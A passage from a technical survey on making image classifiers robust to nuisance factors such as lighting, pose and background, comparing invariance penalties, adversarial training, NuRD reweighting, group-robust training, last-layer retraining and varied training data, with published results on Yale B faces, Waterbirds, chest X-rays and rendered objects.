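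One way to enforce independence is to penalise differences between the representations of different groups. Li, Swersky and Zemel (2014), in *Learning unbiased features*, used a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It converts each representation into a list of features φ(r) and compares the averages:

MMD = ‖ mean of φ(r) in one group − mean of φ(r) over all groups ‖².

If φ(r) = r, the distance measures only the difference between the average representations. With the richer features of a Gaussian kernel and enough data, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

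Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, built this penalty into an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Their encoder takes the image x and the nuisance value z, such as "light from the upper left", and produces a probability distribution over codes r. The decoder then reconstructs x from r and z. Because the decoder receives the lighting separately, r does not need to contain it. Training also keeps r close to a reference distribution that depends on the label but not on the lighting, while a classifier learns to predict y from r. The quantity that training maximises is

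F = B(x, y, z) + α log q(y | r) − β MMD.

B combines reconstruction quality with how close r is to the reference distribution, and q(y | r) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. The weight α sets the importance of classification, and β sets the importance of matching the groups. Louizos and colleagues added the MMD term because some dependence on z can remain despite the rest of the training, particularly when z is correlated with the label. They also warn that an autoencoder trained without labels on such data could lose the information needed to predict y.

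Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues developed, replaces the fixed distance with a second classifier, the discriminator. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, extended this approach to nuisance factors with many values. The discriminator learns to predict z from r(x), while a label predictor learns to predict y from the same representation. During training, the algorithm calculates how each weight affects the errors, and this information, the gradient, passes backwards through the network. Between the discriminator and the encoder, the algorithm reverses its sign. The encoder's weights θ therefore change by

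θ ← θ − η (∂L_y/∂θ − γ ∂L_z/∂θ),

where L_y and L_z are the losses for predicting the label and the nuisance, η is the step size and γ is the strength of the removal. Each step improves the discriminator while changing the encoder in the direction that makes z harder to predict.

The method was originally used for domain adaptation, where z records whether an image comes from the labelled training collection or an unlabelled collection gathered under the new conditions. It therefore requires photographs from the new conditions, but not their labels. The encoders of Louizos and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues take z as an input, so using them also requires knowing the lighting of every test image.

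Xie and colleagues analysed the case of unlimited model capacity and perfect training, in which the encoder minimises H(y | r) − γ H(z | r). Here H(y | r) is the uncertainty about the label y that remains once the representation r is known, and H(z | r) is the same quantity for the nuisance z. If the nuisance is independent of the label, both terms can reach their best values together, and γ does not affect the solution. If the two are correlated, the encoder has to trade lower uncertainty about the label against higher uncertainty about the nuisance.

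*Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that needs no annotations of the nuisance information. An encoder splits the representation into two parts, e₁ and e₂. The label predictor uses only e₁, while a decoder reconstructs the image from e₂ and a copy of e₁ damaged by dropout. Because dropout makes that copy unreliable, details that matter for reconstruction but not for the label tend to end up in e₂. Two more networks learn to predict each part from the other, and the encoder learns to make both predictions fail.

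Jaiswal and colleagues argue that removing nuisance information should generalise to new conditions better than data augmentation does. Augmentation teaches a network to connect each variation it has seen with the right label, which may not help with variations it hasn't seen. If the representation excludes a nuisance factor altogether, new values of that factor should matter less. Their approach removes whatever the label doesn't require, so it can also apply to nuisances that nobody recorded. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (2019), a later version of this work, adds an optional component that uses nuisance labels, but its experiments on nuisance factors don't use that component.

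### Faces under five lighting conditions

Many of these methods are tested on Extended Yale B, which contains photographs of 38 people lit from different directions. The task is to identify the person. Li and colleagues sorted the photographs into five groups, with the light at the upper right, lower right, lower left, upper left or front. They trained on one photograph of each person from each group, 190 in all, and tested on the rest. They report around 2,000 test images, while Xie and colleagues, who say they follow the same split, report 1,096.

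Researchers measure how much lighting information a representation contains by training a separate classifier to predict the lighting group from it. With five groups, random guessing is right about 20% of the time. Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, calculated the best encoder exactly for the case where the label predictor and the discriminator are linear regressions. They compared a linear encoder and a more flexible kernel encoder with earlier methods, including the adversarial method MaxEnt-ARL.

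| Method | Lighting predicted correctly | Person identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on raw pixels | 95–96% | 78% |
| Neural network without a penalty | not reported | 72% |
| Same network with MMD penalty | not reported | 82% |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 44–57% | 85% |
| Xie and colleagues' adversarial training | 57% | 89% |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 40% | 89% |
| Exact solution, linear encoder | 21% | 81% |
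| Exact solution, kernel encoder | 20% | 86% |
| Unsupervised adversarial invariance | 24% | 95% |

Louizos and colleagues report in summary that lighting accuracy fell from 96% to about 50%, while identity accuracy rose from 78% to about 85%. The 50% lies between the results of two classifiers, 43.5% for a random forest and 56.5% for logistic regression. Both are well above the 20% expected by chance, so between a third and a half of the original above-chance lighting accuracy remained.

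The 78% comes from logistic regression on raw pixels, while the 85% comes from a neural network trained with reconstruction, lighting labels and the MMD penalty together. Louizos and colleagues report no result on these faces for the autoencoder without the penalty, so their results can't show that removal alone caused the seven-point rise. Li and colleagues isolate the penalty's effect better because they used the same network with and without it. Accuracy rose from 72% to 82% with the penalty, and to 78% with a simpler version of MMD that compares only averages. But they had no validation set and reported the best result on the test images, which favours the version with more settings to adjust.

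By design, each person appears exactly once in each lighting group of the training set. Knowing the lighting therefore doesn't help in guessing the person, so lighting information can be removed with little loss of accuracy in identifying people. In Xie and colleagues' terms, the two goals of removing lighting information and identifying the person do not conflict here. Sadeghi and colleagues confirmed that the two factors are separable by swapping their roles. After a linear encoder removed identity information, identity could be predicted only 3% of the time, but lighting could still be predicted with 94% accuracy.

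The same balance means that the experiment includes no spurious correlation. It also includes no unseen lighting group, because all five appear in both training and test. The unpenalised network identified every training image correctly but only 72% of the test images, which is the usual sign of overfitting to a small dataset. With only five photographs of each person, building in the fact that lighting is irrelevant means the network doesn't have to learn it from examples, much as a known symmetry does in Elesedy and Zaidi's linear model. The result supports removal more directly as a way to learn from little data than as a way to cope with new conditions.

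Removing more lighting information did not reliably improve accuracy in identifying people. The exact solutions removed nearly all of it and reached 81% and 86% accuracy, while two methods that still allowed lighting to be predicted with 40% and 57% accuracy reached 89%. The methods also differ in other ways, so the effect of removal can't be isolated from the table.

### Angles missing from training

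Jaiswal and colleagues also tested nuisance values absent from training. They used images of 1,393 chair types rendered from 31 directions, training on every other direction and testing on the rest. Their method identified the chair in 74% of test images, compared with 68% for Xie and colleagues' method. A classifier trained to predict the viewing direction (front, left, right or back) was correct for 34% of their representations and 69% of Xie and colleagues'. The shift is mild, because the test directions lie between training directions and every chair appears from all round in training. The comparison also doesn't include an ordinary network.

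In their experiment with handwritten digits, they trained on digits rotated by 0°, 22.5° and 45° in either direction, then tested on those angles and on larger ones.

| Digits | Ordinary network | Adversarial training with angle labels | Unsupervised adversarial invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training angles | 97.4% | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| 55° either way | 82.6% | 82.6% | 85.6% |
| 65° either way | 67.4% | 66.2% | 69.6% |
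| Angle predicted from the representation | 58.6% | 38.4% | 33.8% |

The unsupervised method beat the ordinary network by 3.0 points at 55° and 2.2 at 65°. This directly supports the claim about unseen conditions, but the gains are small, and accuracy still fell by 28 points between the training angles and 65°. The adversarial method also removed a lot of angle information, but was no better than the ordinary network at any angle. Without the two networks that keep e₁ and e₂ separate, the unsupervised method scored 82.9% at 55° and 68.2% at 65°, so most of its advantage depends on that separation.

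Jaiswal and colleagues then thickened or thinned the strokes of the digits, a change that none of the models had seen in training. On the most heavily thickened digits, the ordinary network scored 53.4%, the adversarial method with angle labels 51.9% and the unsupervised method 60.6%. On thinned digits, the scores were 87.2%, 81.6% and 88.0%. Removing a recorded nuisance can therefore leave a classifier more sensitive to an unrecorded one. The results have no error bars and come from encoders with only two layers, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform in a large modern network.

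### Conditions for the argument to hold

The symmetry argument requires that the transformations really preserve the label. If the correct function f* has a part f*⊥ that averaging would remove, the same algebra gives the saving as

E[f⊥(x)²] − 2 E[f⊥(x) f*⊥(x)].

If a predictor has learned this part perfectly, averaging increases its squared error by E[f*⊥(x)²]. For example, a half turn makes a 6 look like a 9. Suppose a classifier correctly outputs 0 for every 6 and 1 for every 9. After averaging over half turns, it outputs 0.5 for both, and its squared error rises from 0 to 0.25. Full rotational invariance would cause this problem, but the rotations of up to 65° in the digit experiment avoid it.

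Removing a nuisance factor from a learned representation also requires that the classifier not need that factor to predict the label. Sadeghi and colleagues compared several methods of removing age from representations of 1,000 credit records. Accuracy in predicting credit ratings was 80.0% on the raw data and between 72.3% and 76.3% after removal. On a larger set of income records, removing gender lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point with the best methods and by almost four with the worst. Using product reviews from different departments of a shop, Louizos and colleagues found that completely removing information about the department did not guarantee better predictions of whether a review was positive.

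The usual penalties also cause a problem when the nuisance and the label are correlated. Both MMD and the discriminator, as described here, compare groups without regard to class, so they push towards r(x) ⟂ z. On the balanced faces, a representation that satisfies r(x) ⟂ z | y also satisfies r(x) ⟂ z, so the penalty doesn't interfere with identifying people. In the car-and-bus data, pose predicts the label, so the penalty works against classification, and full independence would limit accuracy to 60%.

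Developers can avoid this conflict by applying the penalty within each class, for example by comparing cars seen from the front with cars seen from the side. But this requires photographs of each class in several poses. If no bus in the training set faces the camera, there is no front view to compare with the side views, so the penalty does not constrain how the network represents buses.

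## The case for breaking the correlation between nuisance and label

The pose rule in the car-and-bus example fails because it depends on a link between pose and class that later reverses. On this view, developers should break that link during training, and the representation can still contain pose as long as the last layer does not use it. Puli and colleagues develop this idea in the most detail with their method, Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD).

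### Weighting images to balance the data

NuRD assumes that the training and test distributions both have the form p(y) p_D(z | y) p(x | z, y), where only the middle term, the frequency of each nuisance value within each class, can differ between them.

In one distribution of this form, the nuisance and the label are independent. Puli and colleagues call it the nuisance-randomised distribution:

p⊥(y, z, x) = p(y) p_tr(z) p(x | y, z),

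where "tr" marks the training data. Nobody needs to collect new photographs to approximate it. The training distribution can be written as p_tr(y | z) p_tr(z) p(x | y, z), which differs from p⊥ only in its first factor. Giving each training image the weight

w = p(y) / p_tr(y | z)

therefore turns one distribution into the other.

In the car-and-bus data, half of all images show cars, but 90% of the front views do. A car seen from the front gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a bus seen from the front gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. This nine-to-one weighting stops pose from predicting the class.

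Balancing makes estimates less precise because a few images now carry much of the weight. The standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For 1,000 images, it is 360 with a 90% correlation and about 40 with a 99% correlation.

For a nuisance with a few values, such as front and side, counting is enough to calculate the weights. It doesn't work for complicated nuisances, such as the whole border of a photograph, because almost every value occurs only once. For these, Puli and colleagues train a network to predict the label from the nuisance alone and use its probabilities as p_tr(y | z). If the network memorised its training images, it would give every correct label a probability of 1, and the weights would leave the correlation in place. To avoid this, they split the data into five parts and calculate the weights for each part with a network trained on the other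 four.

This version is called reweighting-NuRD. Generative-NuRD instead trains a model to generate images from the label y and the nuisance z, then draws y and z independently to create new training images.

### Why balanced data may not be enough

On balanced data, a feature that reflects only pose is useless for predicting the class. A feature that mixes pose with class can still be useful, and a classifier that relies on it may fail when the correlation changes. Puli and colleagues illustrate this with normally distributed variables. In the version they used for an experiment, the label y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the nuisance z has variance 1 and mean a(2y − 1). A positive a means that class 1 tends to have higher values of z. The "image" consists of two numbers:

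x₁ = y − z + e₁, where the noise e₁ has variance 9,

x₂ = y + z + e₂, where the noise e₂ has variance 0.01.

Take a = 0, so that z and y are independent. The most accurate rule then compares 2.01x₁ + 11x₂ with a threshold. It puts more weight on x₂ because x₂ is much less noisy. Substituting the definitions gives

2.01x₁ + 11x₂ = 13.01y + 8.99z + noise.

The rule still depends on z, which is acceptable on balanced data, where it is right about 73% of the time. If a = −0.9, however, z averages 0.9 in class 0 and −0.9 in class 1. The label still raises the score for class 1 by 13.01, but the nuisance lowers it by 8.99 × 1.8, or about 16.2. Accuracy falls to about 44%, which is worse than guessing, even though this was the best possible rule for perfectly balanced data.

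Adding the two numbers avoids the problem:

x₁ + x₂ = 2y + e₁ + e₂.

The nuisance cancels in this sum, so a rule based on it is right about 63% of the time for every value of a. Compared with the other rule, it is about 10 percentage points less accurate on the balanced data and about 19 points more accurate on the shifted data.

One way to tell the two kinds of feature apart is to ask whether knowing z exactly would improve the prediction. It would if you had only x₂, because x₂ − z is almost exactly y, but not if you had x₁ + x₂. Puli and colleagues call a representation r(x) uncorrelating if y ⟂ z | r(x) under the nuisance-randomised distribution, meaning that once you know the representation, the nuisance adds no information about the label.

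### What an uncorrelating representation guarantees

Because z adds nothing once r is known, it can be inserted into the prediction without changing it. Bayes' rule then gives

p⊥(y | r) = p⊥(y | r, z) = p(y) p(r | y, z) / Σ p(y′) p(r | y′, z),

where the sum runs over the classes y′. Every term on the right is the same throughout the family. The changeable term, p_D(z | y), has dropped out.

It follows that the predictions cannot be worse than those of a model that ignores the image and reports only how common each class is. On a test distribution p_te, Puli and colleagues show that the average log-probability of the correct label is higher than that model's by

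E[ KL( p(r | y, z) ‖ Σ p(y′) p(r | y′, z) ) ],

with y and z drawn from p_te. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is never negative.

This guarantee is weak, since a constant representation satisfies it too. Puli and colleagues therefore also prove a result about the best choice. If no other uncorrelating representation adds information about the label once a particular one and the nuisance are known, then that particular representation is the best of them on every member of the family. It also has the most information about the label on nuisance-randomised data, so a training algorithm can look for it by maximising that information. For photographs of cows and penguins on grass or snow, the animal cut out of its background would be such a representation.

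A representation can be uncorrelating and still contain the nuisance. Suppose half of the photographs in each class have glare. A visual cue indicates the right class 90% of the time in clear photographs, but is no better than chance under glare. (The numbers come from a proof by Puli and colleagues, who use abstract variables.) A representation that contains both the cue and the presence of glare supports 90% confidence in clear photographs and 50% in the rest. It is uncorrelating, even though it shows perfectly whether a photograph has glare.

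In this example, requiring the representation to be independent of glare within each class would lower the best achievable accuracy on balanced data from 70% to 50%, which is chance level. Cars and buses produce the same distribution of representations under glare. If each class must also have the same distribution with and without glare, cars and buses become indistinguishable in clear photographs too.

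NuRD nevertheless imposes this stronger requirement for practical reasons. The objective that follows most directly from the theory rewards accurate predictions and subtracts a penalty, λ I(y; z | r), where I is mutual information, a measure of dependence, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Training on this objective can get stuck at a useless representation, such as one that records only whether there is snow in the picture. Snow and animal are independent in balanced data, so this representation incurs no penalty but doesn't help identify the animal. Adding a little information about the animal may at first increase the penalty by more than it improves the predictions, so training doesn't move away from this representation.

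Puli and colleagues instead penalise I((y, r); z), which measures how strongly the label y and representation r together depend on the nuisance z. This penalty is zero only if r is both uncorrelating and independent of z, so it rules out the snow detector, but also the useful representation in the glare example. They estimate the penalty by training a second network to distinguish real combinations of label, representation and nuisance from combinations with shuffled nuisance values.

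NuRD first balances the data, then removes nuisance information much as the adversarial methods do. On the weighted car-and-bus images, a representation of shape alone can satisfy the requirement, so the penalty no longer conflicts with classification.

### Four experiments with reversed correlations

Puli and colleagues compared reweighting-NuRD with ordinary training on four datasets. Each has two equally common classes, so always predicting the same class would score 50%. In the table, "original" means held-out data with the same correlation between nuisance and label as the training data, and "shifted" means data with that correlation reversed.

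| Data | Ordinary training, original | NuRD, original | Ordinary training, shifted | NuRD, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian variables | 84% | 71% | 39% | 58% |
| Coloured digits | 90% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 91% | 85% | 66% | 83% |
| Chest X-rays | 89% | 75% | 37% | 61% |

NuRD was 17 to 65 points more accurate on every shifted test and 6 to 15 points less accurate on every original distribution.

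The coloured digits closely resemble the car-and-bus example. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% at test, while the digit's shape agrees 75% of the time in both. NuRD reached 75%, the maximum for a classifier that ignores colour. Its 15-point loss on the original data was unavoidable because colour was the better predictor there.

On the Gaussian variables, NuRD scored 71% on the original data and 58% on the shifted data. A rule using only x₁ + x₂ would have scored about 63% on both, so the learned representation must still have depended partly on z.

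Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of composite images, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. Puli and colleagues divided the images so that the background matched the bird in 90% of training images and 10% of test images. They used only the border of each 224 × 224 image, outside the central 196 × 196 pixels, as the nuisance, so they did not have to trace the outline of every bird.

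A model trained on images with balanced backgrounds scored 90% on the shifted test. A classifier that ignores the background could therefore be nearly as accurate on the original data as ordinary training, which scored 91% there. The rest of NuRD's loss of accuracy may come from having few exceptions to learn from. Only about 350 of the 3,510 training images break the usual pairing of background and label, and after weighting they count for half the data.

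The border experiment also compares weighting with removal. When Puli and colleagues cropped out the border and trained normally on the rest, accuracy on the shifted test was 65%, about the same as with the full picture. The centre still showed enough water or land for the network to exploit. Using the border to calculate weights worked better because it also weakens the link between the label and any background left in the centre. Cropping is a crude form of removal, though, and this result doesn't rule out better ones.

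Puli and colleagues combined X-rays from two hospital collections. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one collection and 90% of the healthy cases from the other. Scanners leave traces across the whole image, so cropping cannot remove the difference. Using the border outside the lungs as the nuisance raised accuracy on the shifted test from 37% to 61%. Giving the same answer every time would score 50%. Puli and colleagues, who had shrunk the images to 32 × 32 pixels, say that neither model is accurate enough for clinical use.

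Whether NuRD is worth using depends on how much the correlation is likely to change. If accuracy within each combination of class and nuisance stays fixed, total accuracy changes linearly with the share of images that follow the training pattern. On the figures above, ordinary training is the better choice for Waterbirds as long as at least about 69% of the birds appear on their usual background, and for the X-rays as long as at least about 61% of images follow the training pattern. A developer who expects the correlation to weaken only slightly would therefore lose accuracy by using NuRD.

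The method is also somewhat fragile. Raising the penalty strength λ from 1 to 5 made some training runs on Waterbirds and the Gaussian variables collapse to about 50% accuracy. Even excluding the visibly failed runs, average accuracy on the shifted Waterbirds images fell from 83% to 76%. Generative-NuRD did no better than chance on real Waterbirds images and reached only 41% on the shifted X-rays, so its success depends on the quality of the generator.

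Puli and colleagues compared NuRD only with ordinary training, arguing that rival methods need several environments or a nuisance with few values. They report no results for weighting without the penalty, so the experiments show that the two steps together help, but not how much the penalty adds. On the coloured digits, weighting alone should be enough in principle, because colour and shape are separate features there.

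### Matching the independence condition to the data

Veitch and colleagues and Makar's group developed related methods at about the same time, but with different independence conditions. Veitch and colleagues call their form of invariance counterfactual because it concerns alternative images that nobody observes. They therefore penalise violations of a condition that it implies and that they can check in ordinary data. For photographs, this condition is r(x) ⟂ z | y.

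Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, train with extra labels that record the nuisance. They assume that some part of the image depends on the class but not on the nuisance, and that once the nuisance is known, this part contains everything in the image that helps predict the class. In Waterbirds, this part would be the bird. Their penalty encourages r(x) ⟂ z without conditioning on the label. This condition suits data in which nuisance and label are independent, or have been made so by weighting. On the raw car-and-bus data, it would bring back the 60% limit.

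Makar and colleagues focus on cases where a robust predictor could be the most accurate one even on the training distribution, but models learn a shortcut in practice. They report that their penalties improve accuracy under shift and also let the model learn from fewer examples than usual penalties do, even when the data contain no shortcut. If shape identifies an object's class almost perfectly in most real photographs, then breaking a correlation reduces accuracy on the original distribution less than the table above suggests. The coloured digits are the opposite case, because their shape was designed to be an unreliable cue.

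The conditions of the two groups are closely related to NuRD's. On the nuisance-randomised distribution, y ⟂ z holds by construction. Adding r ⟂ z | y makes the label and representation jointly independent of the nuisance, which is what NuRD's penalty requires. Every counterfactually invariant representation is therefore uncorrelating, but the glare example shows that the reverse is false. NuRD's practical advantage is that it can use a whole image border as the nuisance, whereas the other two algorithms, according to Puli and colleagues, need a nuisance with few values.

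All three methods leave it to the developer to decide how the data arose. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to infer this from the data. In place of a recorded nuisance they use E, a label for the environment each example came from, such as a hospital. They consider three structures:

| How the data arise | Medical example | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|
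| The label causes the features | Symptoms of a disease | r(x) ⟂ E given y |
| The features cause the label, and a hidden factor affects the features | Biomarkers that share a genetic cause with the diagnosis | y ⟂ E given r(x) |
| A hidden factor affects both the label and some features | Vital signs that depend on the disease and its unrecorded severity | r(x) ⟂ E |

Invariant risk minimisation, for example, corresponds to the second condition. If the label causes the features, enforcing this condition may discard useful information or fail to remove the shortcut.

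The method of Behnam and Wang measures how strongly the current representation violates each condition and calls the three results V₁, V₂ and V₃. It then gives condition k the weight

α_k = exp(−βV_k) / Σ exp(−βV_j),

and penalises the weighted violations. While β is small, the three weights are similar. As β increases during training, the weight concentrates on the condition with the smallest violation. The reasoning is that a representation can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, whereas satisfying a wrong one means giving up predictive information. The prediction loss is essential to this, because a constant representation would satisfy the first and third conditions perfectly.

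On simulated data from three environments, the method identified the correct structure in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 examples. With 500 examples, it identified the first structure in only 68% of runs. On five benchmarks built from published causal networks, it was correct in 75% to 95% of runs.

Behnam and Wang's results on images are less convincing. They tested a harder version of the coloured digits, with all ten digits split into two classes and the link between colour and class again reversed at test. Their method found the right structure in 92% of runs, but its accuracy was only 45.2%, below the 50% expected from always giving the same answer on balanced classes. Ordinary training scored 27.2%. CIRCE, which enforces the correct condition from the start, scored 10.3%, so choosing the right condition doesn't ensure that training will satisfy it and remain accurate.

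Behnam and Wang also tested the method on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training on three styles and testing on the fourth. Average accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 62.2% for ordinary training. The structure the method produced differed depending on which style was left out, and a statistical test rejected all three conditions as exact descriptions of the data. They set the strength of the penalty using accuracy on the test style, which a developer facing unknown conditions could not do. The gain also came from training on top of a frozen network. When they trained the whole network, which they did only with photographs as the test style, the method scored 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%.

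### Group-robust training and the last layer

A simpler approach leaves causal structure aside and divides the training images into groups by class and nuisance value. The car-and-bus data have four groups, such as "bus from the front". Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can neglect small groups. Sagawa and colleagues minimise the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

minimise over f: max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g].

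Their algorithm, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), increases the weight of a group while its loss is high. Montasser and colleagues' method does something similar with transformations.

If the correlation changes but the images within each group still come from the same distribution as in training, test accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by how common each group is. It therefore can't be lower than the accuracy of the worst group. The pose rule is right on every car seen from the front and wrong on every bus seen from the front, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The shape rule scores 80% in every group, so group DRO would choose it.

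Large networks make this harder, because a network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no loss in any group. The algorithm then has nothing to correct, but the network may still do badly on new images from the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed unusually strong regularisation, meaning restrictions that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. Weighting individual images has the same problem. According to Puli and colleagues, later work by Sagawa and others suggested that discarding images until all groups are the same size can be more effective than weighting. With the Waterbirds split described above, that would leave roughly 700 of the 3,510 images.

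Retraining only the last layer needs much less computation. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first train a network in the ordinary way on correlated data. They then retrain only the last layer on a small set of images in which the groups are balanced. On Waterbirds and similar benchmarks, this matches or outperforms more elaborate methods.

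The frozen layers cannot learn anything during the second stage, so features that describe the bird must already have been present after ordinary training. The original last layer gave too much weight to the background. This is some of the best evidence that the presence of nuisance information does not cause the failure, because the representation is the same before and after the repair. The result also fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's preliminary finding that, with a constant correlation, a network eventually learns the true signal without forgetting the shortcut.

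However, the useful features may not have come from the correlated data. Networks trained on Waterbirds usually start from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet includes many kinds of bird, so the result may not carry over to objects that ImageNet doesn't include.

The Gaussian example shows another way the repair could fail. If the frozen layers supply x₁ and x₂, retraining the last layer on balanced data would produce the rule 2.01x₁ + 11x₂, which scores about 44% after the shift, whereas x₁ + x₂ would score 63%. Last-layer retraining works when the network already represents object and background as fairly separate features, and its success on Waterbirds suggests that the network does so there.

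### What developers need to know in advance

All of these methods need some information about what may change. Group DRO needs a group label for each training image. Last-layer retraining needs a balanced set, which usually means labelling the groups in at least a small sample. NuRD needs the nuisance's value during training but not at test time. Puli and colleagues mention methods that search for the worst-performing groups without labels, but note that these generally only approximate the solution, even with unlimited data.

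*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) still requires the developer to know the shortcut and all its possible values. It uses a language model to rewrite the part of a text that expresses the shortcut, such as the names and pronouns in a biography when the task is to identify the person's occupation. Behnam and Wang's method does not need the nuisance to be recorded, but it needs data from several labelled environments and was unstable with only two.

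An image border is an easy substitute for a recorded nuisance, but only for some factors. Someone has to judge that the border contains no real evidence about the label, as with the area outside the lungs in an X-ray. The border may show the background and perhaps the lighting, but it shows little about pose, which is visible in the object itself. A developer who wants to break a link between pose and class would therefore normally need pose labels or a reliable way to estimate them.

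NuRD also assumes that every combination of class and nuisance has some chance of occurring in training, because weighting cannot supply missing views. If the training set had no front views of buses, generative-NuRD could produce them only if its generator had learned from another source what the front of a bus looks like.

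## The case for varied training data

The argument for varied training data is that classifiers become robust to pose, lighting and background mainly by training on images in which these vary, and that special training objectives add little. For example, if a training set has no front views of buses, a developer can add some. The evidence comes from experiments with rendered objects and from studies of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. This evidence supports using varied data more clearly than using large amounts of data.

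### Seven million rendered images

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, rendered 3D models of 50 objects from each of 54 classes. They varied the pose, background, size, position in the picture and colour of the light. Each factor had a standard value that dominated the training images, much as upright objects dominate ordinary photographs. The full collection contains more than seven million images.

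They adapted eleven networks already trained on large image collections to the 54 classes in two ways. Linear evaluation trains a new last layer and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, while fine-tuning adjusts every weight. They then tested the networks on new objects from the same classes, changing one factor at a time to values absent from training. The table gives the average accuracy, with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

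| Test images | Linear evaluation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setting | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| New lighting colour | 70.2% (−2.1) | 79.5% (−3.2) |
| New position | 66.5% (−5.8) | 76.4% (−6.4) |
| New size | 49.6% (−22.7) | 62.5% (−20.2) |
| New background | 46.1% (−26.2) | 60.6% (−22.1) |
| New pose | 30.2% (−42.0) | 32.7% (−50.0) |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on new poses slightly, from 30.2% to 32.7%, although Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that it hurts robustness. They base this on the pose gap, which widened from 42 to 50 points because accuracy in the standard setting rose more. For background and size, fine-tuning raised accuracy and narrowed the gap.

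The network's architecture made little difference, but the original training objective sometimes did. MAE, which had been trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, lost 44.7 points on new backgrounds after fine-tuning, compared with about 20 for the other networks. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a network has to attend to the background in order to reconstruct it. An unsuitable objective can therefore make a network less robust, although none of the objectives they tested made networks robust to pose.

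### Which objects have to vary

The next experiments added variation to the training images. Robustness to every factor improved when every training object appeared in some non-standard images. Pose and size needed the most variation, and the gaps for both were still large when half of the images varied.

In a harder version, only some of the objects varied and the rest always appeared in the standard setting. The figures below are averages over the eleven fine-tuned networks, calculated from Ibrahim and colleagues' results for each network. The two middle columns come from networks trained with varied poses, and the last column comes from networks trained with varied positions.

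| Training objects that varied | Standard pose | New poses | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 33% | 76% |
| 5% | 86% | 35% | 45% |
| 25% | 83% | 58% | 68% |
| 50% | 81% | 64% | 74% |
| 75% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| 95% | 73% | 69% | 80% |

Varied poses more than doubled accuracy on new poses, and most of the gain came from the first quarter of the objects. The gap between standard and new poses shrank from 50 points to 4, but about 10 of those 46 points came from lower accuracy on the standard pose. (The standard-pose scores are noisy, since they seem to rest on only 54 test images per run.)

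A little variety in position can be worse than none. The networks already classified objects in new positions well, but when 5% of the objects varied in position during training, accuracy fell from 76% to 45%. It didn't recover fully until about three-quarters of the objects varied. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as overfitting.

In the last version, the factor varied in only 27 of the 54 classes, and for only half of the objects in each. When the factor changed, the fine-tuned networks did far worse on the other 27 classes, by an average of 50 points and by 60 for pose. The gap was 50 points even for lighting colour, which had lowered performance by only 3 points when nothing varied in training.

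A spurious correlation could explain this result. In training, an object under unusual light always belonged to one of the 27 varied classes, so a network trained in the ordinary way could lower its loss by ruling out the other 27 whenever the light was unusual. Weighting could not have supplied the missing images of those other classes under unusual light. If this explanation is right, the experiment is weaker evidence about whether networks can transfer robustness between classes than about what happens when variety is itself a clue to the label.

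Only classes very similar to a varied class did noticeably better. Ibrahim and colleagues measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the class names, so two classes that look alike but have unrelated names would count as dissimilar.

Varying one factor also improved robustness to the others, by 1 to 3 points on average when half of the objects varied. Of the five factors, pose had the smallest gain in robustness when only one other factor varied, but the largest when all five varied together.

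### The limits of altering pixels

Collecting varied photographs is expensive, so developers often make altered copies of existing ones. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this practice explains which changes networks tolerate. Shifting a photograph imitates a change of position, and recolouring it imitates a change in the light's colour. They argue that imitating changes in pose, background or size relative to the background would require manipulating the object itself in three dimensions.

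The hypothesis fits the order of the drops, but the researchers did not test it by training networks with and without such copies. It also fits pose better than the other two factors. A developer without a 3D model can cut an object out of a photograph, enlarge it if needed and paste it onto a new background, but these edits cannot show the object from another side.

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, tested the effects of altered copies directly. Trained annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical images of the same class, and marked which of 16 factors differed. For each factor, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues then calculated an error ratio:

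error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with that factor) / (1 − overall accuracy).

Each image was assigned to the one factor that best matched the annotator's written description. If a network misclassifies 20% of all images and 16% of those that differ mainly in pose, its error ratio for pose is 16/20, or 0.8.

Researchers trained ResNet-50 networks many times, changing only the random seed and the strength of one kind of alteration to the training images. Colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, made the networks more robust to differences in colour and to dark images, but raised the error ratio for pose. Blurring made them more robust to differences in texture, but also less robust to differences in pose. Random cropping helped with pose and with partly visible objects, but made the networks less robust to small objects and unusual backgrounds.

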